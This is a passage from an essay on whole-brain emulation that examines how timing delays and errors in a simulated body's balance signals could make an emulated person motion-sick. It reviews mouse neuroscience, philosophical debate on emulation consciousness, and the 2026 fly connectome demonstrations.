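But a calculation that needs little computing power can still use the wrong numbers. The size and angle of the semicircular canals vary from person to person, and each brain has learned to interpret signals from its own canals. A scan of the brain alone would not record these measurements. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that leaving out the original retina might cause the same kind of trouble as leaving out the spinal cord. They don't mention the inner ear in that passage, but the same reasoning applies to it.

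Existing virtual animals offer little to build on. *Breaking the jar*, an essay in The Transmitter by researchers who build them, reports that most published models are essentially skeletons and that several groups are now adding realistic muscles and sensors. Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025 that researchers did not yet routinely connect brain models to bodies in interactive environments.

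### Simulated time and lockstep

Simulated time is the time that passes inside the emulation, and wall-clock time is the time that passes in the room where the computer stands. They can run at very different rates. In one brain simulation that Sandberg and Bostrom describe, a supercomputer took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of activity in 22 million model neurons. At that rate, an emulated person's blink of a fifth of a second would take about 20 minutes of wall-clock time.

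An emulated person would not notice the computer running slowly, provided that the simulated body and surroundings slowed down by the same factor as the brain. The rule that updates the brain model computes the next state from the present state and the sensory input, and it has no term for how long the computer took. If the balance signal for a certain moment takes an hour to compute, the brain model stays at the previous moment for that hour and then receives the signal at the correct simulated time.

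In this arrangement, called lockstep, the brain and body models both finish one step of simulated time before either starts the next. The Neurorobotics Platform, software from the European Human Brain Project that connects brain models to simulated robots, works this way. *Connecting Artificial Brains to Robots in a Comprehensive Simulation Framework* describes a control program that starts both simulations together and runs each for the same amount of simulated time. When both have finished, the program passes data between them and starts the next step.

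Engineers have slowed time for ordinary software too. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Gupta, Yocum and colleagues slowed an operating system's clocks so that they counted one second for every ten that passed outside. The network kept its physical speed, so a message with a 10 ms round trip took only 1 ms by the system's clock.

Lockstep therefore prevents slow hardware from causing delay in a wholly virtual world, as long as the hardware can pause. Some neuromorphic chips, which imitate neurons with electronic circuits, use continuously changing analog voltages. Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues (2020) point out in *Closed-loop experiments on the BrainScaleS-2 architecture* that such circuits are harder to slow or halt than digital models. An emulation on such a chip would keep running even if the simulation of its body had fallen behind.

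### The delay from coarse exchange steps

Signals become outdated between exchanges even when the brain and body models run in lockstep. If the models exchange data every T milliseconds, the brain model receives the body's state at the start of each step and uses it until the next exchange. The signal's age rises from zero to T milliseconds during each step, averaging T/2, and then resets. This repeated change in age is a regular form of jitter.

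A full loop from sensation to movement can take longer. The Neurorobotics Platform runs its brain and body models in parallel, so neither can use the other's output until the next step. The brain model receives a knock on a virtual elbow up to one step late, and its command reaches the muscles only at the end of the step in which it responds, however quickly it does so. The loop therefore adds between one and two steps of delay, or 1.5 on average. *Adapting Highly-Dynamic Compliant Movements to Changing Environments*, which used the platform to simulate a robot leg, gives the platform's default exchange step as 20 ms, although the physics simulation advances 1 ms at a time. With those settings, the added delay is 20 to 40 ms of simulated time.

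The virtual fly that Eon Systems described in March 2026 exchanges data between brain and body every 15 ms. In each step, Eon calculates the brain's response to its sensory input and then simulates the body's response for 15 ms. If both calculations cover the same 15 ms of simulated time, a command doesn't have to wait for another step, and the loop adds an average delay of 7.5 ms. If the body's calculation covers the next 15 ms, the delay is 15 to 30 ms. Eon acknowledges that a 15 ms step may be too slow for some behaviors.

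In a human emulation, the vestibulo-ocular reflex would probably be one of them. A headset never delays this reflex, because the inner ears, the eye muscles and the neurons between them are all in the wearer's head. In an emulation, it would have to wait for the exchanges between the two models. Suppose a person shakes their head twice a second, with a top speed of 50 degrees per second, and the coupling adds 15 ms to the reflex. The eyes lag behind, and the image slips across the retina at up to

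2 × 50 × sin(π × 2 × 0.015) ≈ 9.4 degrees per second

which is probably enough to blur small print.

A headset delays only the picture, whereas a coarse exchange step also delays the signals from the inner ears and muscles. The senses would agree with each other but lag behind the brain's prediction. In Oman's observer model, the same delay then produces more conflict. If the head accelerates at 500 degrees per second squared, a 15 ms delay leaves each signal 7.5 degrees per second behind. With the sensitivities from the earlier worked example, 0.2 for vision and 1 for the canals, the combined conflict is 0.2 × 7.5² ≈ 11 if only the picture is late and 1.2 × 7.5² ≈ 68 if the canal signal is late too. Both figures are small compared with the 420 that a steadily turning scene produced, and the conflict lasts only while the head is speeding up or slowing down.

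Some of this delay could replace the time that signals take to travel along nerves in a living body. A nerve fibre that conducts at 100 metres per second takes 15 ms to carry a signal 1.5 metres, roughly the distance from the foot to the brain. If a body simulation left out this travel time, an exchange could take 15 ms and sensations from the foot would still arrive on time. The inner ear is only a few centimetres from the brainstem, so leaving out the travel time of its signals would save almost nothing.

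Developers who use lockstep can also shorten the step, though this takes more computing. In an example of how much computing brain models need, Sandberg and Bostrom use steps of 0.1 ms. Exchanging data that often would reduce the added delay to at most 0.2 ms.

### What the virtual fly lacks

Delay is not the fly's only shortcoming. Its senses include taste, smell and touch on the antennae, which virtual dust stimulates. It also has a model of the visual system, but Eon Systems calls the resulting activity somewhat "decorative", because it has little effect on what the fly does. The company says that it has included only a small subset of the senses, and its description mentions no sense of balance. (Real flies have a pair of vibrating organs, the halteres, that sense rotation.)

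Eon also set by hand how strongly each event stimulates the sensory neurons and how sharply the body turns when a steering neuron fires. It describes these values as somewhat arbitrary. In the observer model, the first belongs to S, which describes the sense organs, and the second to B, which describes how the body responds to commands. If these values were arbitrary in an emulated person's body, a command for a 30-degree turn might produce 20 degrees or 40, and every movement would differ from the brain's prediction.

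Eon assembled the fly demonstration largely from published parts, so it is a poor guide to the body engineers would eventually give a person. But it shows that developers can put a brain model into a body long before anyone knows the right settings.

### When the brain does not wait

Lockstep fails when something in the loop cannot wait. A robot that loses its balance falls at the speed gravity dictates, and a living person on a video call keeps talking. If the brain model continues to run while a signal is on its way, then

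felt delay = wall-clock delay × speed-up

where the speed-up is the number of simulated seconds that pass in each wall-clock second. The table applies this rule to a 20 ms delay in what an emulated person sees.

| Speed of the emulation | Speed-up | Felt delay | Effect during a turn at 100 degrees per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real time | 1 | 20 ms | The scene lags by 2 degrees |
| 1,000 times faster | 1,000 | 20 seconds | The scene does not respond until long after an ordinary turn has ended |
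| 100 times slower | 0.01 | 0.2 ms | The scene lags by 0.02 degrees |

In an emulation running in real time, a 20-millisecond delay falls in the range where headset users start to dislike it. If the emulation ran 1,000 times faster, the same delay would last 20 seconds for an emulated woman, who could turn around, cross the room and sit down before she saw any of it happen. She would probably learn to keep still, but latency experiments with living people cannot show how ill she would feel, because none tested a delay close to 20 seconds.

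The slow emulation avoids the delay, but the outside world would run 100 times too fast for it. An adult-sized robot that toppled over in 0.6 seconds would hit the floor after 6 ms of the emulated person's time, too soon for any human reflex. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that early emulations may run slowly if computing power is scarce, which would limit how well they could interact with the physical world.

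In *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation*, Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues (2024) have already run a simplified navigation circuit from a bee's brain on an analog chip that works 1,000 times faster than biology. The circuit used 18 neurons, and a virtual flight of 3.3 minutes took a fifth of a second. The researchers sped up the bee's body, senses and surroundings by the same factor so that all the parts ran on the same time scale, and they put the whole simulation on the same chip.

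That arrangement kept the bee's brain and body together, but the timing was still coarse. The chip updated the body every 0.1 ms, which is 100 ms of the bee's time. The computation time for each update also varied, which could shift the timing of the next nerve signal. At this speed-up, a shift of 0.01 ms becomes 10 ms of jitter for the bee.

Giving a fast brain a physical body is much harder. Schreiber and colleagues (2020) connected the same kind of chip to a simple robot, in which two motors moved a light sensor over a screen. They had to reduce the robot's weight and complexity so that it could move and return signals quickly enough. A robot as heavy as a human body could not respond in anything close to a thousandth of the usual time.

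The economist Robin Hanson discusses smaller bodies as a solution in *The Age of Em* (2016). In the future he describes, a person running 1,000 times faster than a human has a body about a millimetre tall, and gravity seems weaker to them. A body of that size falls its own height in about 14 ms, which would feel like 14 seconds to its owner, whereas an ordinary adult takes about 0.6 seconds. Accurate signals from the otoliths would make the owner feel almost weightless, while a false signal of normal gravity would contradict what they saw whenever something fell.

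Distance adds delay even without a robot. Hanson calculates that people running 1,000 times faster than humans must be within 15 kilometres of one another to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Light covers that distance in 0.05 ms, which they would experience as 50 ms, so a signal and its reply would take 100 ms. This may be good enough for conversation, since Hanson's standard is a delay shorter than reaction time. But if the body simulation ran 15 kilometres from the brain model, the sensory result of every head turn would arrive 100 ms late. Keeping that delay under 20 ms would require a distance of less than 3 kilometres.

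A similar problem arises when people running at different speeds share a virtual world. If one person runs in real time and another runs 1,000 times faster, a virtual room that updates 90 times a second and supplies all their sensations would give the faster person new ones only once every 11 seconds of that person's own time. Developers could avoid this by simulating each person's body at that person's speed and using the shared room only to pass on what other people do. The faster person would then see the other as almost frozen, but this should not cause sickness, because it does not affect the signals about one's own movement.

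Changing speed would also turn a constant delay into a varying one. Hanson expects emulations to change speed temporarily. With a wall-clock delay of 5 ms, someone who switched from real time to four times real time would feel the delay rise from 5 to 20 ms. Headset experiments suggest that a varying delay can be worse than a constant one, at least when the variation recurs every few seconds.

Whether an emulation suffers from delay depends mainly on its design. A digital emulation in a wholly virtual world can avoid nearly all of it, while one that drives a robot in real time cannot.

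### Errors in the balance signals

Even without delay, the body simulation could send the wrong signals. For instance, if the canals respond 10% less than the brain expects, a turn at 100 degrees per second produces a signal of 90. The observer model then gives a conflict of 10 degrees per second in the canals at the start of the turn, although the picture is correct. The reflex that steadies the eyes also turns them 10% too slowly, so the image slips at about 10 degrees per second. The brain could detect this fault easily, since vision and the motor command both contradict the canals.

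A false signal at rest would be worse. The nerves from the canals fire even when the head is still, and the brain interprets a difference between the two ears as a turn. A small programming mistake on one side could therefore make a motionless person feel that they were spinning. With the values from the earlier worked example, a false canal signal of 30 degrees per second gives a felt speed of 10 and a combined conflict of 420, the same as for a headset user who watches a scene turn at 30. The headset user can stop the illusion by closing their eyes, but the emulated person would feel the spinning get faster, because the canals would then be the brain's only source of information about how fast the head was turning. Of the faults a body simulation might have, this one most resembles the caloric test, which made healthy people report feelings of unreality.

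A simulated canal can also cause errors by being too accurate. In a steady turn, the signal from a real canal fades as its fluid catches up with the head, and the brain expects this. A programmer might leave out the fading and send the brain the head's true speed. Consider a person who spins at 60 degrees per second for ten seconds. If a real canal's signal fades with a time constant of 5.7 seconds, it falls to about 10 degrees per second by the end of the spin, then swings to about 50 in the opposite direction when the person stops. The idealised canal would signal 60 and then 0, an error of about 50 degrees per second both times. In a one-second turn, the error would reach only about 16%, so the person might not notice the fault until they made a longer turn, such as when dancing or riding a roundabout.

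Vision and balance can also drift apart. A single record of the head's movement prevents this, but if the graphics and balance programs each update their own copy by adding up small rotations, rounding errors could make the copies diverge. Robots have the same problem because the gyroscopes that sense their rotation drift.

A drift of 0.1 degrees per second is slower than any turn people can feel and would produce almost no conflict at any moment, but after five minutes it would add up to 30 degrees. If the drift tilted the scene, the floor would slope steeply while the otoliths signalled that the person was upright. The brain would certainly detect this mismatch, which could cause sickness according to both the observer model and the subjective-vertical theory. If the scene turned about a vertical axis instead, gravity would not reveal the error, but people would eventually see their hands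 in a different place from where they felt them.

### Wrong gravity and inertia

A virtual world stores the strength of gravity as a number, which could be wrong. If gravity were 10% too weak, tilting the head by 30 degrees would shift the otolith crystals less than expected, with the difference equivalent to about 0.5 m/s². In the model of the subjective vertical, a lasting error of that size would eventually make over 40% of people vomit. But the error might not last, because the model continually adjusts expected gravity toward sensed gravity. The person would also feel light and notice that objects fell slowly.

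Errors in weight and inertia are harder to rule out. If a virtual head is 20% lighter than the original, the same effort from the neck muscles accelerates it 25% faster. When the brain expects to reach 100 degrees per second, the eyes, canals and neck muscles all signal 125. Using a single record of movement for all the senses does not help, because the senses agree and only the prediction is wrong. Experiments on living subjects support this concern particularly well. The weighted helmet described earlier made people ill although their senses agreed, and resistance to a monkey's head movements made its neurons respond as if someone else were moving its head.

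A virtual body with no momentum would probably move too quickly to control, according to Gizmodo, which interviewed Sandberg about virtual bodies. Sandberg guessed that new emulations would spend "an inordinate time" fine-tuning their bodies. If so, newly emulated people may normally experience errors in inertia.

### Collision glitches and sudden jumps

Physics programs often detect a collision only after two objects have overlapped, and then push them apart with a strong, brief force. The floor might jolt a person's foot this way, or make it tremble slightly while it rests there. In the observer model, this is an outside disturbance, like a shove. All the senses register it correctly, and the conflict ends once the brain updates its estimate of the body's motion.

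Occasional jolts should therefore cause little sickness. A conflict of 100 degrees per second for a tenth of a second every ten seconds has the same average square as a constant conflict of 10 degrees per second. The brain would notice the jolts but could not easily distinguish them from real ones, such as bumps on a train. A constant tremble might be more concerning, because shaking too small to notice seems to have made headset users uncomfortable over a long session.

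The simulated body can suddenly change position when a program corrects an earlier error, for example after a lost network message. If the body moves 10 centimetres in one 15 ms step, a balance model that works out acceleration from successive positions would calculate about 45 times the acceleration of gravity, as if the body had been struck. Ignoring the jump would avoid this error, but the scene would then shift without any signal from the inner ears.

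Oman's equations imply a large conflict in the first case. In the second, the result depends on whether the brain interprets the shift as its own movement. Many virtual reality games teleport players because gliding tends to cause more nausea. Presumably a single jump gives the illusion of self-motion no time to build up, but it does disorient players. An emulated person would normally notice a jump, but might miss a small one during a blink or a rapid eye movement.

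### Pauses

The person cannot detect a pause of the whole system from inside. The computer saves the state of the brain, body and surroundings, and the next step starts from that state whether a millisecond or a year has passed, so the observer model predicts no conflict. The person could learn of the pause only from something outside, such as a news report or a clock that shows real-world time. Gupta and colleagues had to deal with similar leaks of real-world time, because some programs could bypass the slowed operating system and read the processor's own counter.

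Changes that operators make while a simulation is paused can have effects after it resumes. *Connecting Artificial Brains to Robots in a Comprehensive Simulation Framework* reports that users can edit the brain model, the surroundings and the connections between brain and body during a pause. If operators rearranged an emulated person's room this way, the person would find that it had changed in an instant.

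A pause of the body alone is different, because the brain keeps running. If the body simulation freezes while the head is turning and the brain model keeps using the last values it received, the canals continue to signal a turn while the picture stands still. If the signals stop, the brain loses the steady firing it receives even from a motionless body. In both cases, the muscles no longer respond to commands. The person would feel paralysed, and the observer model predicts a conflict that lasts at least until the body restarts.

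Speed-up also makes such pauses longer for the emulated person. If a busy computer stops updating the body for a tenth of a second, someone running 1,000 times faster than real time would experience a pause of 100 seconds. Lockstep would make this harmless by pausing the whole system together. This would be difficult on an analog chip whose neurons cannot easily stop, so only the body would pause.

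### How much distortion people tolerate

Sandberg and Bostrom quote tolerances for changes in an object's length of 20% when the viewer isn't paying attention to it and 3% when the viewer is. These figures come from *Obscuring Length Changes During Animated Motion*, in which Harrison, Rensink and van de Panne asked how much animators could stretch a character's limbs without viewers noticing.

Participants watched two connected lines on a screen, which the experimenters described as an arm resting on a table. When participants knew what change to look for and gave it their full attention, they could detect a 2.7% change in length. When the changes varied unpredictably, the threshold rose to 5.6%.

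In other experiments, participants also had to count how often the hand changed direction. When the arm changed length slowly, over four seconds, they detected growth of 6.9% but missed shrinking until it reached 19.7%. The 20% figure therefore applies to the most forgiving conditions, in which the arm slowly shrank while people were busy with something else. When participants instead counted the movements of a separate dot, the threshold for growth rose to as much as 17.6%.

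These results suggest that virtual scenery can be fairly inaccurate. They are much weaker evidence about a person's own body, because nobody in the experiments controlled the arm, felt it or reached with it. A 20% error in the length of a 60-centimetre arm would put the hand 12 centimetres from where its owner expected, which they would notice as soon as they reached for a cup. The experiments did not test balance or delay either. During a turn at 100 degrees per second, a 20% error in the canal signal would make the image slip at about 20 degrees per second.

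Harrison and colleagues also measured only what people noticed, and an unnoticed error might still make someone ill, as the imperceptible shaking seems to have done. Therefore, 3% and 20% are not safe limits for a simulated body.

Sandberg and Bostrom are more convincing on their broader point that a simulation should be plausible rather than physically accurate, as the idealised canal illustrates.

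## Whether an emulated brain would respond and whether the response would be felt

A false balance signal can make an emulated person ill only if it sets off the same chain of events in the brain model as in a living brain. Researchers have recently traced much of this chain in mice, from the vestibular nuclei, where signals from the inner ear enter the brainstem, to nearby centres that handle illness. They know much less about how brainstem activity becomes a feeling of nausea. An emulation could copy the whole chain without anyone understanding it, if the model captured everything the chain depends on.

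### The pathway from balance to nausea

Machuca-Márquez, Sánchez-Benito and colleagues (2021), in *Vestibular CCK signaling drives motion-induced malaise*, looked for the neurons that connect motion to illness. They spun mice four times at 4 g, for about a minute each time. Mice cannot vomit, but after the spinning they moved and ate less, and their body temperature fell by up to 4°C. They also learned to avoid sugar water paired with the spinning. When the researchers silenced the excitatory neurons of the vestibular nuclei, spinning no longer reduced the animals' movement or appetite or made them avoid the sugar water, and their temperature fell less.

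The researchers then activated some of these neurons without spinning the mice. They modified the ones that produce cholecystokinin (CCK), a signalling molecule, to fire in response to light. With the light on, the mice moved less, stopped eating for 35 minutes, cooled by about 4.5°C and learned to avoid the sugar water. So a pattern of firing in the brainstem can produce these signs even when the inner ears sense nothing unusual. A faithful copy of the circuit should respond the same way when a program supplies the input.

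The signs depend on more than one route. CCK neurons send many branches to the parabrachial nucleus, a brainstem area that receives signals from the internal organs. Shining light on these branches alone lowered the mice's body temperature and made them avoid the sugar water, but they moved and ate normally. Tu, Fang, Yang and colleagues also found that excitatory vestibular neurons cool mice through the parabrachial nucleus, and that blocking this route stops motion from cooling them.

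In *The Neural Mechanism of Motion Sickness Alleviation by Anticipatory Sound*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) identified another group of vestibular neurons, which produce the protein cerebellin-2 and hardly overlap with the CCK neurons. Activating their branches to the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region involved in movement, made mice turn in circles. Activating their branches to the solitary nucleus, which receives signals from the gut and helps trigger vomiting in other species, made mice avoid a flavour. Silencing neurons in the parabrachial nucleus weakened this avoidance.

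Wan and colleagues also found that prediction affects the circuit. They spun mice at 5 g for 40 seconds a day for ten days. Some mice heard a noise just before each spin started and stopped, while others heard it at random moments. Over the last five days, the mice that heard the predictable noise circled less, and on the tenth day they ate more. Noise at random moments did not help. In mice that had learned the predictable noise, the cerebellin-2 neurons responded less to spinning, but only when the noise was present. This resembles the benefit car passengers get from warnings. However, the inhibition of these neurons seems to come from the central amygdala, a region better known for its role in fear, so it may not reflect the comparison of expected and actual motion that Oman described.

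It is still unclear whether any of these neurons respond to sensory conflict as such. The cerebellin-2 neurons fired more as the spin increased from 0.05 to 5 g, which could mean only that they respond to strong motion. Forces of 4 or 5 g are far stronger than anything a headset user experiences. Machuca-Márquez and colleagues also warn that changing the activity of CCK neurons may upset an animal's balance, which might cause the other signs. Nobody has shown that the small conflicts a faulty simulated body might produce would drive these neurons strongly enough to cause illness.

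Less is known about the cortex. According to *Cortical and subcortical correlates of perceptual responses during sinusoidal galvanic vestibular stimulation* (2026), researchers have not yet identified a common cortical pathway for nausea and vomiting. Jiang, Qiu and colleagues found in *Bidirectional Modulation of the Claustrum–Postrhinal Cortex Circuit Alleviates Motion Sickness in Mice* (2026) that motion sickness reduced activity in the postrhinal cortex and in the claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons beneath the cortex. Altering the connection between the two relieved the sickness, so higher areas seem to influence the illness as well as respond to it.

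A partial emulation might lack the circuit. A detailed model of a column of mouse visual cortex, for example, contains no vestibular nuclei, so it cannot respond to a balance signal.

A model could also include every neuron but leave out the chemistry. When Machuca-Márquez and colleagues gave mice devazepide, a drug that blocks one type of CCK receptor, spinning no longer made them move less or avoid the sugar water. An emulation that reproduced the wiring but not the action of CCK might resemble a mouse on this drug. Early emulations might therefore get less sick than their originals because they were inaccurate, and making them more accurate could make the sickness worse.

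### What would remain without a gut

During motion sickness in a living person, the brain acts on the stomach, skin and blood vessels, and nerves and hormones carry information about the resulting changes back to the brain. A simulated body built only for seeing, walking and talking might have no stomach, heart or bloodstream. An emulated person with such a body could not vomit, sweat or turn pale, but the brain model might still send the signals that would cause these responses in a complete body.

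Loss of appetite, the urge to keep still and learned avoidance would be more likely to survive, because neurons in the brain can trigger them. The experiments with light support this but do not prove it, because those mice had complete bodies, and changes in the stomach or in body temperature might have contributed to what they learned.

The drug experiment is ambiguous for a similar reason. CCK is also a gut hormone, and the researchers injected devazepide into the abdomen, so it could have acted on both the gut and the brain. According to the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, regulators have already approved stomach drugs that block the same receptor. Devazepide halved the proportion of one type of parabrachial neuron that responded to spinning, without clearly changing activity in the vestibular nuclei. This suggests it acts after the vestibular nuclei. But the parabrachial nucleus also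 receives signals from the gut, so the result does not rule out a role for the gut.

The intestine may also play an active part in motion sickness. HearingTracker's *Gingerol-Rich Extract Derived from Zingiber officinale Roscoe Alleviates Motion Sickness* describes an animal study that attributes ginger's benefits to a signalling pathway in the last section of the small intestine. If other researchers confirm this, a brain without a simulated intestine might be somewhat less prone to motion sickness.

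An emulated brain's response may also depend on hormones. *AVP modulation of the vestibular nucleus via V1b receptors* reviews evidence on vasopressin, a hormone that the brain releases into the blood. Vasopressin levels rise sharply during motion sickness, and infusions can cause nausea or vomiting. Drugs that block some of its receptors protected squirrel monkeys from motion sickness. An emulation without simulated blood would lose any effect that depends on vasopressin circulating through the body. However, Kim and colleagues proposed that vasopressin contributes to nausea from illusory motion by acting inside the brain. If they are right, the brain model could contain both the source of the hormone and its target.

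The feeling of nausea is the hardest part of the response to predict. An emulated person might feel sick in the stomach even if the stomach isn't simulated, much as amputees can feel pain in a missing limb, or might feel dizzy and miserable without any sensation in the abdomen. No experiment has distinguished these possibilities, because nobody has studied an awake human brain without a body.

Leaving out the gut would not necessarily make an emulated person feel better. The brain constantly receives signals from the internal organs, and suddenly losing those from the gut would be another difference from what it expects. Derealization probably depends less on the stomach than nausea does, so an emulated person with no gut might avoid nausea and still find the world unreal.

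### The case that the emulation would feel sick

If a brain model does everything a seasick brain does, functionalists would say that the emulated person feels sick, because they define a mental state by its causes and effects. In a seasick person, nausea arises from conflicting signals about motion, takes up attention, suppresses appetite and makes the person want the motion to stop. A faithful emulation would contain a state with the same causes and effects.

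Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes Tyler Bancroft's argument that brain cells obey physical laws, so mathematics can describe them as precisely as one likes, and a computer can solve the equations. Bancroft concludes only that we must consider the possibility that a simulated brain is conscious. This caution is justified, because the argument shows that a computer could in principle reproduce what a brain does, but concluding that the simulated brain would feel anything also requires functionalism or a similar view.

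An emulation's reports of how it feels are another reason to take functionalism seriously. If an emulated sailor complained of nausea, the complaint would come from the same chain of events as the original sailor's complaints. Anyone who denies that the emulation feels ill must say that the original had something the emulation lacks, even though the two act and speak alike.

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues in *Everything and More* (2022) that whether an emulation would feel its response depends on which theory of consciousness is true. On one theory, a state becomes conscious when the mind has a thought about it. On another, it becomes conscious when many other processes, such as reasoning and speech, can use it. Both are functionalist, so both allow a conscious emulation. On a third, the biological theory, consciousness depends on the particular electrical and chemical machinery of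 living brains. If that is right, the emulated sailor could groan and lie down without feeling anything.

Mandelbaum gives two of the philosopher Ned Block's arguments for the biological theory. One is that nobody can explain how a pattern of brain activity could be identical to a feeling. Mandelbaum doubts that this helps, since the biological theory leaves feelings just as unexplained. The other argument comes from an experiment in which people glimpse twelve letters in three rows. If a cue then picks out a row, they can name three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can name only three or four of the twelve. Block infers that they consciously saw all twelve but could use only a few, and that being conscious therefore can't be the same as being available for use.

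Other philosophers dispute this interpretation. Even if Block is right, he has refuted only the theories that tie consciousness to availability. Some other feature of how the brain processes the letters might explain why people were conscious of them, and a computer might be able to reproduce that feature, since the experiment doesn't show that it must be biological.

Mandelbaum's point about chemistry is stronger, at least against emulations based on wiring alone. A connectome leaves out serotonin, dopamine and many other substances that change how neurons behave. In the worm *C. elegans*, they affect every neuron and synapse. He concludes that functionalists may have to look below the level of neurons for the features that matter, which would make emulation much harder. CCK's role in motion sickness is a good example. But his objection wouldn't apply to an emulation with enough chemical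 detail, and only the biological theory rules out feeling however good the copy is.

Mandelbaum considers the body a much smaller obstacle. Although some philosophers hold that the body is part of the mind, he thinks engineers who could copy a whole brain could easily add equivalents of senses and movement. That may be true if the aim is a mind that works, but they might still not get the inner ear right on the first attempt.

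Mandelbaum also suggests that wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. If so, an emulation without feelings might have no motives and do nothing. On this view, if an emulated person repeatedly tried to avoid turning their head, that would be evidence of feeling. A supporter of the biological theory could reply that the same behavior can occur without feeling.

*J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, a response on Hanson's blog, accepts that nobody knows much about which things are conscious and calls this an old point. That seems a fair summary of the debate, so the third premise is much better supported as a claim about what an emulated brain would do than about what it would feel.

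### Sandberg's precautionary principle

People will probably have to decide how to treat emulations before anyone settles whether they feel anything. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he called this a "better safe than sorry" strategy. Under this strategy, we would assume that an emulated animal may be as conscious as the original and avoid causing it pain, perhaps by giving it virtual painkillers or leaving out the systems that produce pain.

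By this rule, running an emulated mouse with a false canal signal deserves the same scrutiny as spinning a living mouse. But a programmer, unlike a researcher who spins a mouse, might cause the disturbance without knowing it. Sandberg's two remedies might not be enough, because an animal that cannot feel pain might still become nauseated.

The analogy works less well for a partial emulation. A model of only the vestibular nuclei and parabrachial nucleus has no living counterpart whose treatment could serve as a guide. Sandberg's principle also gives no probability that an emulation is conscious, so it does not establish how much cost or delay a precaution is worth.

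Sandberg expects emulated animals to come before emulated people, so the first subjects would be unable to describe their symptoms. Chomanski points out that such animals would struggle to communicate their choices, and that their consciousness might be even harder to establish than that of emulated humans.

Sandberg thinks we would learn something philosophically relevant by asking a human emulation whether it was conscious and in pain. But a faithful copy of somebody who believed they were conscious would say it was conscious whether the functionalist or the biological theory was true. Its answers would therefore be better evidence of whether it was responding as a seasick person does than of whether it felt anything.

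### Signs of sickness in an emulated rodent

Researchers already study motion sickness in rodents, which cannot vomit or report how they feel, by looking for other signs. *Expression of Calcitonin Gene-Related Peptide in Efferent Vestibular System and Vestibular Nucleus* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2012) describes several, including learned avoidance of a taste and pica, the eating of things that are not food. *No Gain No Pain* (Idoux, Tagliabue and Beraneck, 2018) found that motion sickness weakened the reflexes that steady a mouse's eyes, and suggests that this weakening may protect the animal from further sickness. Baylor College of Medicine's *Motion sickness brain circuit may provide new options for treating obesity* points to cooling as a sign that mice share with people.

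Most of these signs would be harder to interpret in an emulated rodent because they depend on the simulated body, and a fault in that body could produce the same signs.

| Sign | What the body simulation must include | What else could cause it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving less | Limbs that obey commands | Fear, or muscles that respond wrongly |
| Cooling | Production and loss of heat | An error in the heat model |
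| Eating less, or pica | A mouth, food and signals of hunger | False signals from the gut |
| Avoiding a flavour | Taste and thirst | Avoidance without any nausea |
| Weaker eye reflexes | Canals and eye muscles | Canals that respond too weakly |

Even in living mice, a single sign of sickness can mislead. In one experiment by Machuca-Márquez and colleagues, shining light on the excitatory vestibular neurons stopped mice from eating ordinary food for half an hour, but mice given the same light still drank a chocolate-flavoured liquid. A researcher who tested an emulated mouse only with treats might wrongly conclude that it was well. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, the spun mice switched from tumbling to circling after five days, but on the tenth day they were still eating less and cooling more than unspun mice. Someone who watched only for tumbling would have thought they had recovered.

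Learned avoidance seems to be the closest thing we have to evidence that an animal dislikes what is happening to it. But Machuca-Márquez and colleagues acknowledge that their mice may have avoided the sugar water without finding it disgusting. They didn't check for gaping or chin-rubbing, which rodents do when a taste repels them.

Emulation would allow a better test. Researchers could start two copies of an emulated mouse from the same saved state, give one an accurate body and the other a delayed balance signal, and compare their behavior. They would need many pairs, because the copies would come to behave differently even without the delay. If the delayed copies consistently ate less and later avoided the place where the signal had been delayed, the delay would be the likely cause. But by Sandberg's principle, the researchers should treat the experiment as making many mice ill.

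### Rats in virtual reality

A disturbance might also leave an animal's behavior largely intact. In *Impaired spatial selectivity and intact phase precession in two-dimensional virtual reality*, Aghajan, Acharya and Moore (2015) recorded from the rat hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, where many neurons normally fire only when the animal is in a particular place. They held each rat's body in position while it explored a virtual space, so the scene moved but the rat's inner ears did not sense matching movement.

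In the virtual room, the neurons were much less selective for place than in the real world, whether the rats foraged at random or pursued goals. According to PsyPost, over half of the neurons that were active in the real room shut down in the virtual one, and the rest tracked how far the rat had walked rather than where it was. The rats still explored and performed their tasks, so someone watching only their behavior could have missed the change.

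Other experiments suggest that balance signals matter but are not the whole explanation. In *Spatial cell firing during virtual navigation of open arenas by head-restrained mice* (Chen, King and colleagues, 2018), mice that could turn their heads from side to side in virtual reality had neurons that showed the usual spatial patterns, though less precisely than in a real arena. Turning gave the canals a real signal, which may have helped. But *Gaze-informed, task-situated representation of space in primate hippocampus during virtual navigation* reports that about half of the recorded primate neurons were selective for place, even though the animals received no balance or muscle signals from moving through the maze.

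The neuroscientist Mayank Mehta, who worked on the rat study, told Live Science that human brains probably respond as the rats' did (*Virtual Reality Affects Brain's 'GPS Cells'*). The primate result is a reason to be cautious about this.

Operators could look for such changes more easily in an emulation than in a living animal, because they could read the activity of every model neuron. They could compare the emulated hippocampus with recordings from real animals and check whether it still distinguished between places. But abnormal firing would not show that the emulated animal was suffering, just as the rats' recordings do not show that the rats felt sick or found the virtual room unreal.

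### The fly demonstrations of 2026

The popular demonstrations with the male fly connectome began in September 2026, when Google Research and its partners released a version with over 166,000 neurons. TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) describes how the software engineer Alex Wormuth connected it to the shooting game Doom. Each frame of the game stimulates the model's sensory neurons, and a program converts the resulting activity into game controls. Damage to the player stimulates two dopamine cells, which is meant to help the model learn. Another developer, Jessica Paquette, connected the connectome to Super Mario 64 and posted a clip of Mario repeatedly flying into a wall.

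A Reddit user worried that people were torturing a virtual fly. Mineault, who denied that such simulations were uploaded flies, replied that they were not conscious either. He found that most demonstrations whose code he could locate did not run a complete loop from sensation to movement through the connectome. One played the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its developer said that it had been overtrained on a single track, and it made little use of what was on the screen. Others trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, and that program could perform the task however the connectome was wired.

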